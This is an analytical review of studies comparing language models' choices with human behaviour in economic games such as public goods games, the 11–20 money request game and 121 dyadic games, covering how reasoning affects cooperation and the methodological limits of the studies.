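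Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by a similar amount, 57.7 percent. This result is harder to interpret because a request to reconsider can suggest that the first answer was wrong. GPT-4o nearly always cooperated at first, so any tendency to change its answer would have lowered the rate.

Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. When the models could pay to penalize someone who had taken points from a third person, GPT-4o did so in 98 percent of trials and o1 in 59 percent. The DeepSeek and Claude models punished more with reasoning in some games and less in others.

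### How the calculation lowers contributions

In the public goods game that Li and Shirado used, players who care only about their own points do best by contributing nothing. A contribution of 100 points is doubled and split equally among the four players, so the contributor gets back only 50.

| Number of others who contribute | Points from contributing | Points from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
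| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A model that works this out finds that keeping the points earns 50 more in every row. Keeping is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other players do. The player doesn't need to predict or trust the others, so the prompt's statement that trust and future interaction were uncertain doesn't affect the argument.

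However, the best choice in the table depends on whether the player cares about their own points or the group's. Each contribution also raises the group's total by 100 points, so a player who cares about the group has reason to contribute. The prompt didn't specify either goal. In one example that Li and Shirado describe, GPT-4o listed five reasoning steps of its own, the last of which was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The model introduced the selfish goal in its plan for reasoning, and its conclusion followed from that goal.

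A quick answer skips these steps. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback favours cooperative replies, which would explain why models often cooperate when they answer quickly. They also speculate that reasoning methods carry over a win-or-lose approach from earlier programs built to beat people at poker. The results can be explained without that second idea, because a player who wants only to earn points, and doesn't care whether others earn more or less, reaches the same conclusion.

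Reasoning can also lead to cooperation when the situation gives a selfish player grounds for it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, a study from August 2026, all nine models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a standard one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it, and six models moved steadily from always defecting at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating at 100 percent. If two players are certain to choose alike, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and mutual cooperation has the higher payoff. Greater reasoning effort brought the models closer to this formal argument.

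*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models also adapt to their partners in repeated play. The partner's strategy strongly affected how much Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated (an effect size of 0.844 on a scale from 0 to 1). It tended to affect models without reasoning less. In a harmony game, where cooperating is the most profitable choice, the reasoning models cooperated every time and the others did not.

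### Groups that can reward and punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models would sustain cooperation if they could enforce it. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two institutions. Both multiplied their members' contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. Members of the sanctioning institution could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

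With all seven agents in one institution, an agent gets back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes (1.6/7), so a selfish agent contributes only to gain rewards or escape punishment. If all agents contribute all their tokens, each earns 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

The human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

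| Players | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning institution (%) | Free-riding (%) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9 in the final rounds | near 0 in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 0.88 |
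| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four types by how their contributions changed. The four models without special training in reasoning became increasingly cooperative. The o1-mini agents increasingly defected until contributions collapsed. The o3-mini agents with low or medium reasoning effort kept contributing about half of their tokens whatever happened. The o1-preview agents and the o3-mini agents with high reasoning effort swung between cooperation and defection.

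In one round, an o1-mini agent in the institution without sanctions noted that the others usually gave about 10 tokens, then wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". This is the dominance argument again, and here too the prompt had not set maximizing its own payoff as the agent's goal.

The paper's title overstates how generally reasoning produces free-riders. It fits the two o1 models well, but o3-mini's average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, so the rise may not be reliable. The o1-preview figure also comes from a single run.

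Llama 3.3 70B's contributions were the closest to people's, but it reached that level with hardly any punishment, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Free-riders would therefore have faced less risk of punishment among Llama agents than among people.

### Why the reasoning effect comes and goes

Affonso's data include three pairs of models with and without reasoning, and cooperation rates differ little within each pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8 percent of decisions without reasoning and 39.3 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 percent without reasoning and 26.5 percent with it. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model in the third pair, cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6 percent against 31.0.

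One likely reason is that the standard models in this study also wrote a few sentences about their choice, so the comparison may have been between shorter and longer reasoning. Another is that the game was repeated. The dominance argument is decisive in a single round, but over ten rounds with a partner that reciprocates, a selfish player does better by cooperating until near the end, so careful reasoning does not clearly favour defection.

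Cooperation can also break down without reasoning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) switched reasoning off and varied how many past rounds the models could see. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99 percent of prisoner's dilemma decisions when it saw one past round and in 25 percent when it saw 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100 percent of the time, however many rounds it saw.

The same Llama model contributed 94 percent of its tokens in the game with sanctions but cooperated in only 20 percent of decisions in Affonso's games, where it cooperated slightly more often after a partner defected than after a partner cooperated. No one has explained this 74-percentage-point difference, which is nearly as large as the 79-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 in the prisoner's dilemma. A model's cooperation rate therefore means little without the prompt, partners and payoffs that produced it.

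### Newer models and a shared risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six copies of a model start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every copy puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 by the end, each copy keeps what it has left. Otherwise, they all lose their remaining units with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

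If each player pays an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 unless the loss occurs, which has probability p, so each earns 40(1 − p) on average. Paying an equal share therefore earns the group more on average only when p is above 0.5. In the original human experiment, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent.

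Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every risk above zero. Gemini's groups reached the target in every game, including those with a risk of 10 percent. Four models also paid when there was no risk and the money achieved nothing. The exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid nothing at zero risk and about 20 units at every other level.

Huynh and colleagues then told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's payments fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. At a risk of 10 percent, both still paid about 20 units. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted to the level of risk, paying 7.7 units at 10 percent and 20.1 at 90 percent.

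Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked, in separate calls, which strategy had the higher average payoff. Their answers changed with the risk, but the amounts they paid hardly changed. A very cautious player might pay at low risk, but caution can't explain paying at zero risk. The models seem to have followed the familiar rule of paying an equal share even when they could work out that it had the lower average payoff.

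### Fast and slow decisions in people

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak. In that study, people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. Rand and colleagues inferred that people cooperate by intuition and that reflection can make them selfish. The models show a superficially similar pattern. GPT-4o responded in 1.85 seconds on average and usually cooperated, while o1 took 25.89 seconds and usually didn't.

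The human finding is still disputed. A 2016 meta-analysis by Rand supported it, but Capraro and Cococcioni reported the same year that extreme time pressure made people more self-regarding. Decision times are also weak evidence about what reflection does, because people who decide quickly may differ from those who decide slowly. For example, someone with a firm habit of sharing may decide quickly because they have little to think about.

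Even if reflection makes people somewhat more selfish, it doesn't turn most of them into free-riders. The students in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment filled in a contribution table with 21 rows, which is about as deliberate as decisions in laboratory games get. Half of them were still conditional cooperators, and fewer than a third were free-riders.

GPT-4o almost always gives and o1 usually refuses, so neither plays the way people do. Human play isn't a compromise between them either, though a mix of the two models can produce the human average. At their opening rates of 95 and 20 percent, a group of one GPT-4o player and three o1 players would start with about 39 percent cooperation, close to the 40 percent of their tokens that people in Zurich contributed in the first round.

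Li and Shirado ran such mixed groups for ten rounds without telling the models how long the game would last. When the two models played together, GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more. o1 earned more than GPT-4o within a group, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5 percent and ended below 50 percent. The two models' contributions became more alike, whereas people's contributions in Zurich kept falling, to about a tenth of their tokens.

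## The 11–20 game: models that reason too little or too much like textbooks

When a player in a social dilemma departs from the human pattern, it is hard to tell whether the player cares differently about others or reasons differently about what they will do. The 11–20 game, which isn't a social dilemma, mostly rules out the first explanation. It is the cleanest test of whether a model reproduces the spread of human strategic thinking, because each answer corresponds to a number of reasoning steps.

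### The rules and the levels

In *The 11-20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) had pairs of players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Each player received the amount they asked for, and a player who asked for exactly one shekel less than the other received an extra 20.

The naive choice is 20, the largest guaranteed sum. A player who expects the other to choose 20 does better with 19, one who expects 19 does better with 18, and so on.

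| Level | Expects the other player to ask for | Asks for | Earns if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No expectation | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 2 | 19 | 18 | 38 |
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 37 |
| 4 | 17 | 16 | 36 |

Game theorists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player ignores the opponent, and a player at any higher level assumes the opponent is exactly one level below and chooses the best reply. The highest level is 9, at which a player asks for 11.

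A deeper level of reasoning is not always better, since asking for 16 earns the bonus only against someone who asks for 17. The best reply to 11 is 20, so the reasoning goes in a cycle. The game's only symmetric equilibrium is therefore a random mix of requests from 15 to 20, each of which earns 20 on average.

Arad and Rubinstein also ran two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the costless version, every request below 20 guarantees 17, so undercutting further costs nothing. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) reprints the results, given here in percent.

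| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, basic version | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 108 people, basic version | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 72 people, cycle version | 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| 53 people, costless version | 8 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |

In the basic version, almost all people reasoned at most three levels deep. They most often asked for 17, which was also the most profitable request against that group. Because 30 percent of the others asked for 18, a request of 17 earned 23 shekels on average (17 + 0.30 × 20), compared with 20.2 for a request of 19.

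### Eight models against 108 students

Gao, Burtch and colleagues gave the basic game to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two Claude 3 models and four Llama models in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2025). Each model played 1,000 times, in a new conversation each time, and the researchers compared its answers with those of the 108 people.

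GPT-4 answered 19 every time. Claude 3 Opus nearly always did the same, and Claude 3 Sonnet nearly always answered 20. Among the better-known models, only GPT-3.5 gave answers spread over all the levels. Its average was 15.5, compared with about 17.1 for people.

Gao and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which on their scale is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. GPT-4 scored 0.50, and the other seven models scored between 0.39 and 0.56. A program that always asked for 17 would score 0.33, so it would match the human distribution better than any of the eight models did.

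Some of the models' answers came from misreading the rules. GPT-3.5 sometimes explained a request of 12 or 16 as the highest amount it could get, and the Claude models sometimes wrote that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. A request of 20 looks like level 0 whether the player ignored the opponent or got the bonus rule backwards. These explanations may not show what produced an answer, but they make it risky to infer a model's depth of reasoning from its request alone.

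GPT-4 also asked for 19 every time in both variants. Gao and colleagues write that people's choices barely change in the costless version, but in the table above, requests for 17 fall from 32 to 9 percent and requests for 19 rise from 12 to 40 percent. GPT-4's answers were therefore closer to people's in the variants, but only because people's choices had changed.

### Attempts to make the answers more human

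Gao and colleagues then tried a long list of remedies. The table shows the divergence from the human distribution for two of the models.

| Help given | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Told to think step by step | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Told that the task matters to the user's career | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Told that it is a human player | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Instructions in Chinese | 0.56 | 0.38 |
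| Worked examples choosing 18, 19 and 20 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Worked examples choosing 11, 12 and 13 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Arad and Rubinstein's paper supplied | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 0.01 (GPT-4o) | 0.03 |

Rewording the instructions barely changed GPT-4's answers, except that the Chinese version moved them from 19 to 20. The researchers also recruited 143 people in the United States, recorded their age, income, religion and other attributes, and gave these descriptions to the models as personas, but the models' answers became no more varied.

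Worked examples strongly affected the models' answers. Gao and colleagues describe this as copying, but their figures suggest that some models continued the sequence instead. After examples with the answers 20, 19 and 18, Llama 2 7B's divergence was exactly what it would be if the model had answered 17 every time. After examples with the answers 11, 12 and 13, GPT-3.5 always answered 14. Since 17 is the most common human answer, a model can match it by continuing the first sequence, without reasoning about an opponent.

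Only the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The researchers had fine-tuned it (trained it further, changing the model itself) on 108 answers in the same proportions as the human results, along with reasons they had reconstructed. The test then compared the model with that same distribution, so the result shows that GPT-4o can learn to produce a given spread of numbers, but not that it would match people's answers in a new version of the game. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on records from many psychology experiments, scored 0.20.

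When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same setup in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet had switched from nearly always asking for 20 to nearly always asking for 19. They call the changes over time small, but this one is a difference of a full level of reasoning.

### Whether the models had memorised the game

A model could match human play by remembering published results. To check for this, the researchers asked each model 100 times to recite the instructions of the 11–20 game and of the better-known beauty contest. In the beauty contest, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. The models recited the instructions correctly 75 to 100 percent of the time for the beauty contest and almost never for the 11–20 game.

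Gao and colleagues suspect that memory partly explains why earlier studies found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. Checking whether a model can recite a game's rules can't settle this. A model may have read about a game without being able to recite its rules, and being able to recite them doesn't show that it used a remembered answer.

Kader and Lee (2024) provide more evidence in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They had six models answer each game 100 times. The table gives their estimates of the average number of reasoning steps. In the two-player guessing game, a less familiar variant of the beauty contest, the players have different targets and limits.

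| Player | Beauty contest | Two-player guessing game | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with thinking | 4.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.51 | 1.00 |

The estimates are rough. The human figure for the beauty contest could be anywhere up to 1.09, and under a second estimation method Gemini matched or exceeded people in the 11–20 game. Still, o1-preview reasoned further than people in both guessing games and less far in the 11–20 game, so whether its reasoning is too shallow or too deep depends on the game.

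The textbook reasoning in the beauty contest starts at 50 and repeatedly takes two thirds, giving 33, 22 and 15, and moves towards the only equilibrium, 0. When Kader and Lee changed the multiplier to four thirds, so that the same reasoning leads up to 100, o1-preview's estimated depth of reasoning fell from 4.42 steps to 0.95. The human estimate did not fall, though it was still low at 0.36. Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training text mostly covered versions in which the numbers go down.

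### Models that can follow the levels

When newer models, at least, fail to match people, the cause may not be an inability to reason. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, altered the 11–20 game so that players ask for 50 to 70 and get the largest bonus for undercutting the other player by exactly two. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and remembering an answer from the original game doesn't help.

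Four models were told how deeply the opponent reasons, from level 0 to level 9. Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro gave the exact best reply in 88 to 91 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 49 percent, but its reply was within one level of the best one in 99 percent. Its individual steps were correct, but it tended to stop one step early.

The models also did well in this game when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves, answering correctly 80 to 91 percent of the time when those moves contained little noise. On the same task in an auction and a bargaining game, accuracy fell to 18 percent or less. Across the four games, the models tended to reason several steps too far against a level-0 opponent, even when they had correctly identified what that opponent would do.

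Players of the 11–20 game ordinarily don't know their opponent's level of reasoning. They make different guesses about it, which accounts for much of the variation in the amounts they request. A model that makes the same guess in every conversation requests the same amount each time, however well it can calculate the best reply to that guess.

With no special instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 percent of runs. Manning and Horton therefore built a varied group of players from the model by writing ten descriptions, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and calculating which mixture of them came closest to the choices of the 108 people. This mixture reduced the gap between the model's distribution and people's by 89 percent on the researchers' measure. It also reduced the gap by 71 percent in the cycle version and 84 percent in the costless version, whose results they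 had not used to choose the mixture.

For comparison, the researchers made a second group in which each player always picked a fixed number. This group perfectly matched the distribution of the students' choices in the basic version but did worse than plain GPT-4o in both variants. A perfect match can therefore come from players who would give the same answers under any rules. The mixture of levels did better because its players responded to the rules, but the researchers had taken its variety from a theory that already described these students well. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) extends such simulations to 884 redesigned versions of the game.

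### Models as static players

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, offers a general explanation for the mismatch. On this account, a model recognises the kind of game it is playing and retrieves a level of reasoning that its training associates with such games. The model is "static" because this level stays fixed from round to round, whereas a dynamic player would revise its expectations as others moved, or reason backwards from a known last round.

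Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes on a single-round beauty contest and a ten-round public goods game with the same payoffs as in Zurich, but not on the 11–20 game. Teo combined the sizes with different temperatures, framings and other settings, for a total of 360 combinations, and compared the results with data from 96 people in St. Gallen.

People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round at every model size, and under no combination of settings did contributions fall as fast as people's. Yet when Teo asked the largest model what it would contribute for various contributions by the others, its answers rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from them, a degree of conditional cooperation fairly similar to people's.

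Teo concludes that the model has a rule for responding to others but doesn't update its play. A flat curve doesn't prove this. If every player contributes 5 tokens plus half of the others' average, a group that starts at 10 tokens stays at 10, even though every player is responding to the others. The average contribution table in Zurich has a similar slope, but contributions under it hold steady only at about 1.7 tokens. Two rules with similar slopes can therefore lead to very different curves, depending on how much a player gives when the others give nothing. Pairing the model with partners whose contributions rise or fall would be a better test.

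Teo's tests of the game's length are more convincing. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another than when the game had ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature, whereas people typically give less.

This may not hold for other models. Kader and Lee had groups of 11 copies of the same model play the beauty contest for ten rounds with feedback, and all six models moved towards the equilibrium. The reasoning models started with guesses comparable to people's and changed them at a comparable rate. In Affonso's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating entirely in the last round. Teo accepts that larger models may be able to reason backwards from the end. The prompts also required the Qwen models to respond with only a number,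 so they couldn't work through the steps in writing.

The beauty contest results depend on an assumption about where reasoning starts. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which Teo treats as shallow because a level-0 player is supposed to guess 50. But 44.44 is also two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have started at 100 and taken two steps. The 11–20 game largely avoids this problem because 20 is an obvious place to start.

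### What a number game can say about cooperation

In the 11–20 game, both players always receive the full amount they ask for, and only the bonus depends on what the other player does. Arad says the game calls only for self-interested behaviour. A model's answer, such as GPT-4's request for 19, therefore reveals little about whether it would share, punish, keep a promise or contribute to a public good. Affonso's results support this, since the 25 models were fairly similar in games of strategic depth but very different in games of cooperation.

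The game is more informative about claims that models can stand in for people in general, because one clear failure in a simple game refutes such a claim, although it doesn't show how often models fail elsewhere. Expectations about others also matter in social dilemmas. The Zurich players' contributions followed their expectations more closely than their own contribution tables, so a simulated group whose members all expect the same thing would also lack some of the variety in human cooperation.

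Claude 3 Opus sometimes justified asking for 20 as fair, which Gao and colleagues attribute to a belief that larger requests let the other player gain more. The difference is small, since the other player can earn at most 39 if the model requests 20 and 38 if it requests 19.

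## A model that matched people across 121 games

The best match so far between a model's choices and people's comes from a study that varied the payoffs across a family of games. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) had three small open models play 121 two-player games that people had already played. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, tended to cooperate more in the games where people cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.89 between its cooperation rates and theirs. A model that plays the same way whatever the payoffs, as GPT-4 did in the 11–20 game, would show no correlation.

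### The human experiment

*Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014. Each visitor played 13 to 18 rounds on a tablet, with a new anonymous partner and new payoffs every time, so each round was in effect a one-shot game. Two randomly chosen colours stood for cooperating and defecting. Points earned players tickets in a lottery for 50-euro vouchers.

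In every game, each player got 10 points if both cooperated (R) and 5 if both defected (P). The payoff for cooperating with a defector (S) ranged from 0 to 10, and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) ranged from 5 to 15, both in whole numbers. That makes 11 × 11 = 121 games, with about 69 human decisions for each. Apart from borderline cases, the games fall into four kinds.

| Game | Payoffs | The more profitable choice | People's cooperation rate (%) | Nash equilibrium (%) |
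|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T above 10, S below 5 | Always to defect | 29 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | T below 10, S below 5 | The same as the partner's | 46 | 50 |
| Snowdrift | T above 10, S above 5 | The opposite of the partner's | 40 | 50 |
| Harmony | T below 10, S above 5 | Always to cooperate | 80 | 100 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. A stag hunt has two equilibria in which the players don't randomise, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In snowdrift's symmetric equilibrium, both players randomise between cooperating and defecting. The 50 percent figures are therefore averages over many games. People cooperated 49 percent of the time overall, almost the same as the 50 percent that the equilibria give, but their rate differed from the equilibrium rate by 29 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 20 points in harmony games.

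### Five kinds of player

Since each person played many different games, the researchers could check whether individuals were consistent. They calculated each person's cooperation rate in each of the four kinds of game, then used an algorithm to group people with similar rates. It found five groups, and still found five when they left out up to 55 percent of the players. It found no clear groups in a shuffled version of the data.

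| Type | Share of players (%) | Cooperates when | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30 | S ≥ T | Avoids ending up behind the partner |
| Pessimist | 21 | S > 5 | Picks the choice with the better worst outcome |
| Optimist | 20 | T < 10 | Goes for the highest possible payoff |
| Trustful | 17 | Always | Expects the partner to cooperate |
| Undefined | 12 | About half the time | None |

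The envious type is the largest and the oddest. In a harmony game with S = 6 and T = 9, cooperating earns 10 instead of 9 if the partner cooperates and 6 instead of 5 if the partner defects. But a cooperator whose partner defects gets 6 while the partner gets 9. Envious players avoid this by defecting, which earns them a point less than cooperating would. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues mention status-seeking and lack of trust as other possible motives, so the label is only one interpretation of the pattern.

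The shares and rules together predict how often a group of people will cooperate in any of the games. The percentages below were calculated for this report and are not published figures. Each is the total share of the types that cooperate in that game, plus 6 points for the undefined players, who are counted as cooperating half the time.

| S | T | Game | Types that cooperate | Predicted cooperation |
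|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | Prisoner's dilemma | Trustful | 17 + 6 = 23% |
| 3 | 8 | Stag hunt | Optimist, trustful | 20 + 17 + 6 = 43% |
| 8 | 12 | Snowdrift | Pessimist, trustful | 21 + 17 + 6 = 44% |
| 6 | 9 | Harmony | Optimist, pessimist, trustful | 20 + 21 + 17 + 6 = 64% |
| 8 | 7 | Harmony | All four | 20 + 21 + 30 + 17 + 6 = 94% |

Over all 121 games, the same sum gives an average of 47 percent, close to what people did. In the stag hunt and snowdrift games, the rate is near 45 percent because some types nearly always cooperate and others nearly always defect, not because everyone is undecided. The two games divide the types differently.

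### Getting an answer out of the models

Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model played every game 20 times, with no persona beyond the standard "You are a helpful assistant".

The festival's instructions worked badly, so the researchers rewrote them through repeated trials. They cut the background, called the options A and B, and replaced the lottery tickets with an imaginary 10 euros per point. They avoided words such as "opponent" and "cooperate", which seemed to produce textbook answers. They also told the models that the difference between the two players' points had no effect on the prize, because the models kept playing to outscore the other player even in harmony games.

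They then compared four ways of obtaining a choice:

- **Simple extraction.** The model replies with only the letter of its choice. Llama's cooperation looked almost random.
- **Double extraction.** The model writes a long answer, and Qwen picks out the letter. Llama began to cooperate more in harmony games.
- **Multi-step extraction.** The prompt also tells the model to group the four outcomes by its own choice and compare them. Llama now cooperated more where S ≥ T and less where T was above 10.
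- **Logical verifier.** Qwen also reads each long answer and rejects it if it contains a wrong comparison, misunderstands the rules or reaches a conclusion that contradicts its reasoning. The model then plays that game again. Only at this stage did Llama's pattern closely resemble people's.

Some games kept producing faulty answers. When a round of replays fixed none of them, the researchers switched the filter off for those games, so up to a quarter of the answers in a game went unchecked, mostly in games where S and T were both high.

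All final results below use the filter. The squared gap is the average of the squared differences between the model's and people's cooperation rates, so a lower value means a closer match.

| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Squared gap from people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | | | |
| Llama | 0.402 | 0.89 | 0.031 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.568 | 0.79 | 0.065 | 0.93 |
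| Mistral | 0.722 | 0.70 | 0.091 | 0.60 |

Qwen played close to the equilibrium. Mistral matched neither people nor the equilibrium well. It cooperated mainly when T was 10 or less, which is roughly the optimist's rule.

### How good a match 0.89 is

Any model that responds to the payoffs will correlate with people to some extent, because both people and equilibrium players cooperate more when cooperation has a higher payoff. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for these correlations. Qwen followed the equilibrium and still reached 0.79. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports that the equilibrium itself correlates with human choices at 0.62 in a much more varied set of 2,416 one-shot games.

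A very crude rule can also produce a high correlation. If every player followed the envious rule, cooperating in the 21 games where S ≥ T and defecting in the other 100, their cooperation rates would have a correlation of about 0.88 with the rates that the five types predict, even though they would cooperate only 17 percent of the time. Most of the correlation therefore depends on a single boundary on the grid. This calculation is in neither paper, and the correlation with the raw human data would probably be slightly lower because those data contain sampling noise.

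The squared gap is better evidence for Llama, because it penalises a player whose rates have the right pattern but the wrong size. The all-envious population would score about 0.13, and guessing 47 percent for every game would score about 0.055. Llama's 0.031 is lower than both, while Qwen and Mistral do worse than the constant guess. But 0.031 still means a typical error of about 18 percentage points per game (√0.031 = 0.176). Some of that is chance, since a rate measured from 20 plays can easily be off by 10 points.

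### Whether the human results shaped the method

The researchers tried several versions of the step-by-step instructions and of the filter, and kept the ones that produced the most cooperation in games where S ≥ T. They describe these as harmony games, in which cooperating is the only sensible choice. Selecting versions this way seems to test logic without needing human data.

But cooperating is also the more profitable choice in the six harmony games where S is below T, such as the one with S = 6 and T = 9. The line S = T matters because the largest group of people in Barcelona switched from defecting to cooperating there, not because it has a special role in the game theory of these games. By selecting on that line, the researchers built part of the human result into their method, intentionally or not, and it is the part that contributes most to the correlation.

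This can't explain the whole match. Instructions that made a model cooperate in every game would also have met the criterion, yet Llama cooperated much less below the line. The researchers also used Mistral's results when they chose the step-by-step instructions, but its correlation was only 0.70. However, Cera Palatsi and colleagues picked Llama for the later analysis because it matched people most closely of the three models, so 0.89 is the best of several attempts and higher than one should expect from a typical model.

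The filter's prompt is another possible influence. It contains six sample answers, three of them marked as good. Two of the good ones cooperate, both in games where S is above T, and the third defects in a game with T = 15 and S = 1. One of the bad examples also cooperates, so cooperating alone doesn't mark an answer as good, but Qwen may still have been more likely to reject cooperative answers in games where S is below T. Comparing the choices in rejected and accepted answers would show whether it was.

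Llama resembled people as a group only after the researchers had filtered out its logical errors. Nobody filtered the festival visitors' answers this way. Cera Palatsi and colleagues compare their filter to an attention check, but some of the human data presumably comes from people who misread the table or chose carelessly, perhaps including many of the undefined players.

Llama's boundary at S = T may not have the same cause as people's, either. In the original games, S ≥ T means that the worst result of cooperating is at least as good as the best result of defecting. With S = 8 and T = 7, for example, cooperating earns 10 or 8 and defecting earns 7 or 5. A model that has just grouped the outcomes by its own choice can make this comparison without considering the partner's points, which the prompt had told it to ignore. When S is below T, the two ranges overlap and the comparison is harder.

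### Whether Llama had read the study

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues made *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* freely available in August 2016, about eight years before Llama 3.1 came out. The paper's public dataset lists every decision with its values of S and T. The paper or the dataset could have been in Llama's training text.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues reply that the three models learned from similar text but played very differently, and that Llama also gave orderly answers in games that no one had played. Neither point rules out memory, because models can retain different things from the same text, and a model that had picked up a rule such as "people cooperate when S is at least T" could apply it to new games too.

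Llama's near-random play under simple extraction is stronger evidence against plain recall, because a model that had stored the human rate for each game should have shown some trace of it when asked for a single letter. Gao and colleagues checked for recall of the 11–20 game by asking models to recite its instructions, which would be easy to repeat here. A better test would be to change R and P while keeping the incentives the same, since the published rates are all for games in which those payoffs are 10 and 5.

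### An average without individuals

Nothing links Llama's plays of one game to its plays of another, so the data contain no players who could be envious or trustful.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues accept this limit. They aimed to match the population rather than simulate participants, and they present doing without personas as an advantage. That makes it simpler to estimate an average, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what happens when an envious person meets a trustful one. Llama also tended to make the same choice almost every time within a game, where people are often divided.

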